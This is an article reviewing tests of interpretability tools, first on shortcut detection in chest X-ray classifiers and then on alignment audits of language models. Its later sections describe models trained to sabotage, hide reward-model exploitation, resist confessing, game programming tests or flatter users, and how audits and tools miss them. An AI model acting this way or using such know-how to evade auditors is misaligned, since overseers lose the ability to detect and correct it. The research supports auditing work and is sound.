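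The other test used pictures of a square on a plain background, where the brightness of the square was strongly linked to that of the background. The dictionary came from singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which the activations vary most. It recovered the two brightnesses, but its features for the square's position mixed the horizontal and vertical directions, because the method uses only how much the activations vary and any rotated pair of axes can describe a position equally well. Bender and colleagues had also trained the underlying network to represent these properties, so they could easily be harder to separate in a network trained on hospital images.

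One example from MAIRA-2 suggests that a feature learned from real data may mix two findings. Turning up the feature for pleural effusion added an effusion to the report, but it also changed an "area of developing infection" to possible atelectasis, which often accompanies an effusion. The feature may represent both conditions, or MAIRA-2 may have inferred one from the other, and a single report isn't enough to tell which.

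Conversely, one cue can be spread over many features. Goodfire's tube agent found 24 features for tubes and lines among only 120 candidates, and some of the best-described features in the MAIRA-2 dictionary appeared to be duplicates. To measure the consequences, Bender and colleagues removed a single shortcut direction from a network's activations and retrained a linear classifier on what was left. On the pictures of squares, this eliminated 53% of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 85% when they retrained it on edited images. On photographs of faces, where hair color was linked to sex, the figures were 23% and 71%. So if an auditor switches off one drain feature and the diagnosis doesn't change, they can't conclude that the model ignores drains, because other drain features may supply the same information.

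## Whether people find a shortcut they have not been told about

Researchers who test interpretability tools usually know which shortcut the model has, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model has to discover it. Researchers who suspect that a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can pick X-rays with drains, make a saliency map for the pneumothorax output and check whether it marks the drain. Even the "spurious agent" that Fel and colleagues used had a list of typical shortcuts to work from.

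Whether an auditor finds a shortcut they have not been told about may depend on which images they look at. Suppose a hospital tag appears on 2% of the X-rays, and the auditor inspects the saliency maps of 50 chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 has the tag is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even if one does, the auditor still has to notice the tag and realize that it matters.

The main study of this problem is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues. They used the spurious score to separate models that rely on a shortcut from control models, then tested saliency maps, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

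### Saliency maps of a planted tag

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on three tasks: judging bone development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming a dog's breed from a photograph. In each task, they planted a cue in the training images of one class. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They made maps with input gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They took the correct map for a reliant model to be one that marks the cue and nothing else. They had three main measures:

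- **Known-signal detection** compares a reliant model's map of an image containing the cue with the correct map. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares a reliant model's map of an image without the cue with a control model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the reliant model's map looks normal.
- **The false alarm measure** compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the cue. A high score is bad. A second version compares the control model's map with the correct map for the reliant model.

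The table gives the scores for the tag, with hands first and knees second.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| False alarm, between the two models | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
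| False alarm, against the correct map | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.61 / 0.63 |

On the hand X-rays, the reliant models' maps resembled the correct map fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But the control models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models did not use the tag. On the knee images, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the reliant models and 0.48 for the controls. On the dog photographs, input gradients scored higher for the control models (0.76) than for the reliant ones (0.71).

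Some of this similarity may come from the measure. SSIM scores any area that is black in both maps as a perfect match, and the correct map for a small tag is almost entirely black. Adebayo and colleagues describe their hand maps as quite faint, so a control model's map could score well without marking the tag. Measuring each map's brightness inside the tag would have shown whether this happened.

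Knowing about the blur did not help much. Its known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.21 on hands and 0.13 to 0.31 on knees. The measure may be too strict here, because the correct map covers the whole background and gradient maps rarely mark such a large area evenly. An appendix table also gives blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 under a label that the paper doesn't define. If those scores measure the same thing, they contradict the low ones. However, TCAV also missed the blur, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on the maps.

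### Reading the cause-for-concern scores

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that saliency maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 on hands fits that conclusion. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, and the paper describes SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as "weak" similarity. By this measure, the reliant models' maps looked quite different from the control models' maps, which should have been a warning sign.

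The low scores also don't show that an auditor would have found the tag. Two networks trained from different random starting points can produce different maps even if neither has a shortcut. The researchers trained five control models, so they could have measured how similar the controls' maps were to each other. If that similarity was also about 0.37, the difference between the reliant and control models' maps has nothing to do with the tag.

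An auditor also usually has one model and no control to compare it with. None of the images used to produce these scores contains the tag, so no map of them could highlight it. People would probably struggle to discover the tag from such maps, but the scores are poor evidence for this.

### Concepts and influential training images

TCAV needs named concepts, so a radiologist marked six parts of the hand that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers added the planted cues as further concepts. TCAV then detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms for the control models. With only the six parts of the hand as concepts, its scores did not differ significantly between the models that relied on a planted cue and the control models. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but an auditor who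 tested only anatomy would have had no warning of the shortcuts.

A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that ACE might therefore miss hidden shortcuts. This may be too pessimistic for the tag, because an auditor needs only one group of tag segments, and a quarter of the tagged images might be enough to form it.

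The third kind of tool, influence functions, estimates how much a model's error on a test image would change if one training image counted for more:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here x_t is the test image, x_i is the training image and ℓ is the model's error on an image. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Because this is hard to calculate for a large network, the researchers calculated it for a linear model they trained to imitate the network.

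When a test image had the tag and the model relied on it, more of the most influential training images had the tag too. Someone who noticed this could work out the shortcut, but only after choosing a tagged test image. A common quality check measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose for the models that relied on the tag, probably because all the tagged training images were in one class. An auditor who used this check would have trusted the faulty models more.

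### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, who judged models that classified dog breeds, not X-rays. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not mention them to the others. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

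| What participants saw | Control model, uninformed | Control model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been told about the shortcut didn't clearly reject the models that relied on it, whichever tool they used. Those who had been told clearly rejected these models only when using TCAV, which names the suspicious concept and shows a score for it.

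The tools had some effect on uninformed participants. Their median rating of the reliant models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with an explanation added. The paper marks the results for all three tools as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, participants rated the control models one point higher than the reliant ones. With influential training images, they gave both kinds of model a 3, so those images may just have made them more skeptical. A lower rating also doesn't show that a participant had identified the cue.

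How these results would carry over to radiology is unclear. Most people know what a dog looks like and can see that a map marking a tag is wrong. They would have more trouble judging a map of a child's hand, but a radiologist would know which bones matter.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. They tested this by training a classifier to do the participants' job:

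1. For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 control models from different random starting points.
2. They produced explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which kind of model it came from.
3. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

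The name comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error in bits would be

L = 1 − D(reliant, control)

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers weren't accurate enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The images were computer-generated shapes from two public collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The study used integrated gradients for the saliency maps.

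| Images and cue | Saliency maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All of these scores are above 0.5, including those for noise, a diffuse cue. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that a cause-for-concern score means little on its own. They made one set of artificial maps that always marked what the model used, and another of random noise. The cause-for-concern scores were 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random maps, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect tool from a useless one. Their own scores were 0.82 and 0.51.

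But the classifier had trained on explanations from 70 models with the same cue, so the shortcut was hardly new. An auditor with one unfamiliar model has no such examples. A better test of discovery would have been to train the classifier on models that relied on the square and test it on models that relied on the stripe.

On 3dshapes, the real maps scored 0.98 to 1.00 even on images that had no cue and didn't belong to the cue's class. A correct map of such an image contains no information about the shortcut, and the ideal maps scored 0.49 on these images. The classifier must therefore have recognized the reliant models by some other trace of their training. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in these maps that a person could use. Their results show that saliency maps contain information about a model's training, which is much weaker than showing that the maps help someone discover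 a shortcut.

### Why another X-ray study was more favorable

Sun and colleagues concluded that SHAP and Attri-Net, which Adebayo and colleagues had not tried, can reliably identify reliance on a shortcut. But they tested an easier task, because they scored only images on which the cue flipped the prediction and they knew which pixels belonged to the cue.

Guided backpropagation is the only method both studies tested, and their results for it don't conflict. Adebayo and colleagues found it the most prone to false alarms of their four saliency methods, and Sun and colleagues found it among the gradient-based methods that did poorly. Sun and colleagues left testing with people for future work, calling it the "ultimate assessment" of such tools.

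### Radiologists and other clinicians

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a study of this kind in which two radiologists reviewed 240 positive predictions from a classifier trained on seven X-ray collections. The predictions covered six findings, and half were false positives. The radiologists saw each case once with three gradient-based saliency maps and once with a counterfactual, a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappear. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

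With the counterfactual videos, their confidence rose by 0.15 points on average for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false positives (p = 0.57). So the videos made them slightly more confident when the model was right but didn't help them notice when it was wrong. The results were better for lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, an implanted medical device, for a mass, and this was obvious in the video because the port shrank.

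One radiologist came to believe that the model was using the chest tube to detect pneumothorax. This is the closest any of these studies came to an expert discovering a natural shortcut in an X-ray model. But the study didn't edit the tube to check, and the radiologist may already have known about the problem, which researchers had been publishing on for years.

Confidence is also a poor measure of whether someone has found a shortcut. If a model correctly reports a pneumothorax because it detected the chest tube, a radiologist who notices this should become less confident in the model. The study would have counted that as a worse result, because it treated a confidence rating of 5 as ideal for every correct prediction.

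A much larger trial asked whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a biased model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays, and half of them saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions. According to Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and nobody told the participants which predictions were biased. Each participant saw three cases with one of these biases:

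- a high score for pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over;
- a high score for heart failure in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- a high score for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.7-point harm to a 7.2-point benefit from heatmaps. In one example, the heatmap for the age bias marked bones outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

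This is good evidence that heatmaps are not a dependable safeguard in clinical use, where US regulators had hoped clinicians could check a model's reasoning. It is a less direct test of auditing, because the participants' job was to diagnose the patient and three biased cases gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The filter was also a diffuse cue, which a heatmap can't locate.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. In another, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactuals more than two kinds of saliency map. Neither result shows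 whether anyone could find a shortcut. To measure that, researchers would have to give radiologists a mixture of reliant and control X-ray models and ask them to name what was wrong with each.

### AI agents that look for shortcuts

An AI agent can run many more experiments on a model than a clinician has time for. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that audits a medical image classifier in under ten minutes for less than $0.50. It prompts the user to describe where the model will operate, then picks tests from a fixed catalogue of image changes, such as blur, brightness and compression. Its output for CheXpert classifiers included a warning that other hospitals would have different X-ray equipment.

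These tests cover some of the diffuse changes that saliency maps handle badly. But a drop in accuracy on blurred images doesn't show that the model uses blur as a shortcut, because blur also hides real signs of disease. ModelAuditor would probably miss a chest drain, because a drain isn't a diffuse change.

Tools that generate their own concepts are less restricted. *S²COPE* (2026) tested one on photographs of skin, in which colored calibration patches tend to accompany benign growths. Without being given labels for the patches or any mention of them, the tool produced concepts such as "orange circular marker", much as the ranking by Janizek and colleagues had found "wiring" on X-rays. The classifier relied on the patches, since pasting one into images of malignant growths that it had classified correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. Filtering the training images by the relevant concepts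 and retraining reduced this to 59.9%. However, the researchers used patch labels to choose those concepts, and the shortcut was already well known.

The most thorough test of discovery used everyday photographs. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 object detectors, each with a known dependence on something else in the picture. For example, one responded strongly to a bird only if there was a beach behind it. Their agent, SAIA, doesn't know what the dependence is. It works in a loop:

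1. It proposes a cue and tests it by generating or editing images and recording the detector's scores.
2. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions of new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right.
3. An image generator produces them, and if the detector's scores don't fit, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

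SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' behavior better than those of three simpler methods, including an ensemble of ten agents that didn't check their conclusions. In another test, a language model compared the descriptions with the right answer, and SAIA's lead was modest. When the dependence was strong, the language model preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Every detector had a dependence, so the test doesn't measure how often SAIA would report one that doesn't exist.

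SAIA was worse at finding dependences that contradicted common associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. The researchers suspect that the language model's prior associations limited which hypotheses it tested. This could be a serious problem in radiology, where a shortcut may be something no textbook mentions. SAIA would also need an image generator that could change one detail of an X-ray without altering the rest.

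They also built ten detectors that each depended on two cues. SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases when a detector needed both at once, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These figures are rough because there were only five detectors of each kind. But an X-ray classifier could easily have several shortcuts that each work alone, and an agent that stopped after finding the drain would miss the heart-monitor wires.

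## What the X-ray tests imply for auditing frontier models

Developers audit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for faults that nobody has described in advance. The X-ray tests suggest that developers should not trust an interpretability tool to clear a frontier model if the tool misses the chest drain in a small classifier that depends on it. A tool that finds the drain could still miss faults in a frontier model, because finding a known shortcut in a small classifier is easier.

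The point about easy cases is hard to dispute, because a drain is a visible object with a name and most researchers who tested tools on it knew what to look for. The point about misses needs qualifying, because a tool can fail on an X-ray classifier for a reason that doesn't apply to other models. Grad-CAM can't separate a drain from a nearby lung edge because it works on a coarse grid of image blocks, and a text model has no such grid. Fel and colleagues also argue that larger models encode abstract concepts in representations that are easier to read, so a dictionary that fails on a small network might do better on a large one.

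If a tool misses a known shortcut in an X-ray model, the miss should count against using it to audit frontier models only if the cause is likely to exist in those models too. One such cause is that the tool reports what a model encodes without showing what the model relies on.

### What carries over

A language model has to encode many things that it should not act on. Fel and colleagues point out that a model must recognize that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. A feature for harmful content can therefore be active in a model that behaves well, and an auditor who took that feature as a sign of bad behavior would raise a false alarm.

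An audit also produces more false alarms than a test for chest drains, because it checks for many possible faults at once. If an auditor checks for 100 faults with a tool that has a 5% false alarm rate for each, a model with none of those faults will still set off about five alarms.

To measure that rate, testers need control models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and used two versions without that training as controls. A researcher who didn't know which were which read the results from an automated auditing agent and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because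 clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of transcripts.

This audit examined behavior, not activations, but the same design would also work for testing an interpretability tool. The test would need more models, because with three saboteurs and two controls, even a perfect result is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 29% and a false alarm rate as high as 84%. The controls were also imperfect because both misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released.

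### What does not carry over

When a saliency map marks a tube on an X-ray, a radiologist can recognize it. Interpretability tools for language models produce lists of feature descriptions, or a paragraph of text for each token, and auditors have no equivalent of anatomy to check these outputs against.

A pneumothorax classifier has a single output, so a tester can measure how much one number changes. A language model's behavior is spread over many words and varies from one response to the next, so researchers have to define a behavior and count how often it occurs.

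Auditors can still add or remove a cue if it is part of the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. When asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), the model misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the two parameters were renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This shows that the misleading names caused most of the errors, and it is the same kind of evidence as swapping a laterality marker on an X-ray.

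An objective that a model learned in training isn't in the prompt, so nobody can delete it and run the model again. The closest equivalent is to train a fault into a model on purpose and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the version they audited, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired it in two stages:

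1. The model trained on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

In their version of the task, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate in its output.

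*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective in the original game. People can play only once, because they then know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The searches and the interpretability tools were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents may do worse on other models.

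How much the sparse autoencoder helped in that experiment also depended on its training data. Agents could win with one trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. That would make it much less useful to an outside auditor, who usually can't get the training data.

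They repeated the audit with tools trained only on generic text. One was a sparse autoencoder and the other was a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which also learns by rebuilding activations but has to pass them through ordinary English. One copy of the language model, V, turns an activation h into a written description. Another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

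L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned known reward model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. An auditor of an X-ray classifier would have a similar problem if the dictionary had a feature for each kind of tube but none that showed how the classifier used them.

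*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the NLA's success rate at 12% to 15%, which is four to five times that of the baselines but still low. At 13%, ten independent runs would produce at least one correct answer about three-quarters of the time, but the auditor would then have to recognize it among the wrong ones. The results also depended on the choice of layer. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

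### Reading activations against questioning the model

A test on one model can't show whether access to internals generally beats questioning. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

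The auditor was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
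| Prompts from a helper model that made the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty, by adding a direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The best methods used only the model's text. Five tools used its activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one to see which words it would predict. The easiest models had behaviors planted with documents and received the milder training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points when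 the behaviors were planted with documents and 3.8 points when they were planted with conversations.

Overall, the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model, but it helped in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best text methods.

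In other cases the agent failed to use a good clue from the dictionary. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was active, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The people in the 200-person study had similar difficulty with maps of dog photographs, even though they could recognize a dog.

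The X-ray tests require both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. AuditBench gives only the first, because every model in it has a hidden behavior and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An agent that knew the 14 behaviors and always submitted the same ten would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The real agents did not have that list, but a tool that only prompted them to name common faults could still have raised their scores. A fair test would include models with no planted behavior and count wrong guesses.

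Another study found a large advantage for access to internals. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted faults. They had implanted false beliefs in 20 of these themselves and took the other 13, which had odd habits or gave harmful advice, from other researchers. They compared each model with the one it came from:

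1. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. They translated these differences into words.
3. They also added them, amplified, to the altered model's activations while it answered ordinary questions.

One model had acquired a preference for cats through extra training on sequences of numbers. When researchers amplified the difference this training had made and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee". An agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the extra training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

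These results don't contradict AuditBench, because the method needs a copy of the model from before it had the fault. A developer might have one, but a frontier model usually acquires its faults during the same long training that gives it its abilities, so subtracting an earlier version would show thousands of changes.

The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger in steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. *Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, argues that they can outperform simple baselines at this task. That could help someone correct a fault, but they would already have to know which behavior to change.

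### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Minder and colleagues could read the differences even on text unrelated to the fault. They warn that this suggests narrow training leaves a trace that a naturally acquired fault might not. They suspect overfitting, because every training example shared one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the fault less well. Planting a red square on X-rays has the same weakness, because that shortcut may also leave a trace that a naturally acquired one would not.

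A planted fault might also be easy to find just because it is strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless faults: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each fault in seven ways and kept its strength roughly constant by adjusting the training so that most versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to find it with four interpretability tools.

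The tools' success varied greatly with how the faults were planted. The method the researchers consider most realistic alters part of the data in one stage of a model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end, and it often made faults harder to find. Faults were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another faulty model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

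This is strong evidence that a tool's score on one kind of planted fault doesn't predict its score on another. It doesn't show which kind is most like a real fault in a frontier model. No method of planting was the easiest for every tool and fault.

CHIVE, a system from Karvonen and colleagues, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's ordinary responses instead of relying on planted behavior. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, such as the one with the renamed parameters. Another agent then reads the original conversation and predicts whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior, and its predictions are checked against the experimental results. An edit counts as having an effect if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less.

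The researchers gave the predicting agent an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, choosing these tools because each had helped in audits of planted faults. The agent predicted no better with any of them than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under test and three families of predicting agent. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but the result didn't change.

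The reason is again the difference between encoding a cue and relying on it. The tools' outputs almost always described both the cue in the prompt and the behavior. But among the edits that changed the behavior, only 0.6% had an NLA output that explicitly described the cue as the cause.

An auditor can look for a planted fault by checking for anything that seems out of place. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. In the CHIVE cases, nothing looked out of place because the cause was already in the prompt.

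The other side also has a reasonable case. Most of the CHIVE behaviors were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a short story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. The models in AuditBench were also trained to hide their behavior, which makes them harder to question than a model with an ordinary fault. When the cause isn't in the prompt, only a planted fault lets testers know for certain what they should find.

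So planted faults are still worth using as a set of varied tests. If a tool fails on a fault that is easy to read, as sparse autoencoders often have, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a natural one. Tools that pass must also succeed on faults that entered through more ordinary training.

### Sycophancy that nobody could see in the data

In the same paper as their chest drain experiment, Fel and colleagues also studied a natural fault in a language model, sycophancy. They measured sycophancy as how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after they told it the answer was wrong.

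The model was OLMo 3, whose training data are public. Its sycophancy rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns to favor one reply in each pair it is shown. Most of the preferred replies came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is far more sycophantic, and OLMo 3 apparently learned sycophancy from the overall contrast between the two. A language model that checked the data judged less than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones.

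The researchers calculated a direction for sycophancy by taking the difference between the model's average activations with and without the behavior, before DPO. They then looked at the text in the DPO data that activated the direction most, the usual way to name a feature. The pattern looked no different from a random direction's. When a language model labeled the direction without knowing what it was, most of the labels were about formatting, standard phrases and the beginnings or ends of passages. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated the direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.

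Yet the direction could be used to control what the model learned. They added a penalty to the training:

Penalty = λ × average of [(∇s(z) · v) × (z · v)]²

Here z is the model's activations, v is the sycophancy direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score s measures how strongly the model favors the preferred reply, so ∇s(z) · v is the same kind of directional derivative that TCAV uses. Multiplying it by z · v accounts for how active the direction is. With this penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before DPO and still gained most of the abilities that DPO normally adds. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

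In the X-ray result, by contrast, the images that most activated a drain feature showed a drain, so a language model could name it. An auditor browsing features in OLMo 3 would probably have dismissed the sycophancy direction as related to formatting, even though training against it changed the behavior. The word list from Visual Concept Ranking had a milder form of this problem, since "purpura" turned out to refer to a dermatologist's ink.

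The experiment is much better evidence that the direction matters than that anyone could have discovered it, because the researchers already knew about the sycophancy and built the direction to represent it. Some other penalties based on the same direction failed, so the success also depended on the form of the penalty.

### Interpretability in system cards

Karvonen and colleagues explain on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the company frequently uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 cards, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for things the models had not put into words, such as a suspicion that they were being tested or reasoning about how a grader would score them. The tools are attractive in these cases because nobody knows the right answer, but that also makes their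 results hard to check.

The NLA went through some checks of this kind during and after the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. To see whether it could detect unspoken suspicion of a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to make the suspicion stronger or weaker. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test:

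- Suspicion appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced it.
- In ordinary coding sessions, which served as a control, it appeared in 2 of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering the model toward or away from awareness of a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

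This resembles the X-ray experiments in which researchers varied how strongly a cue predicted the disease. It is good evidence that the measure follows something related to suspicion, but it doesn't show how often the measure detects suspicion when it is present. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. Detecting suspicion also doesn't show that it changed the model's behavior.

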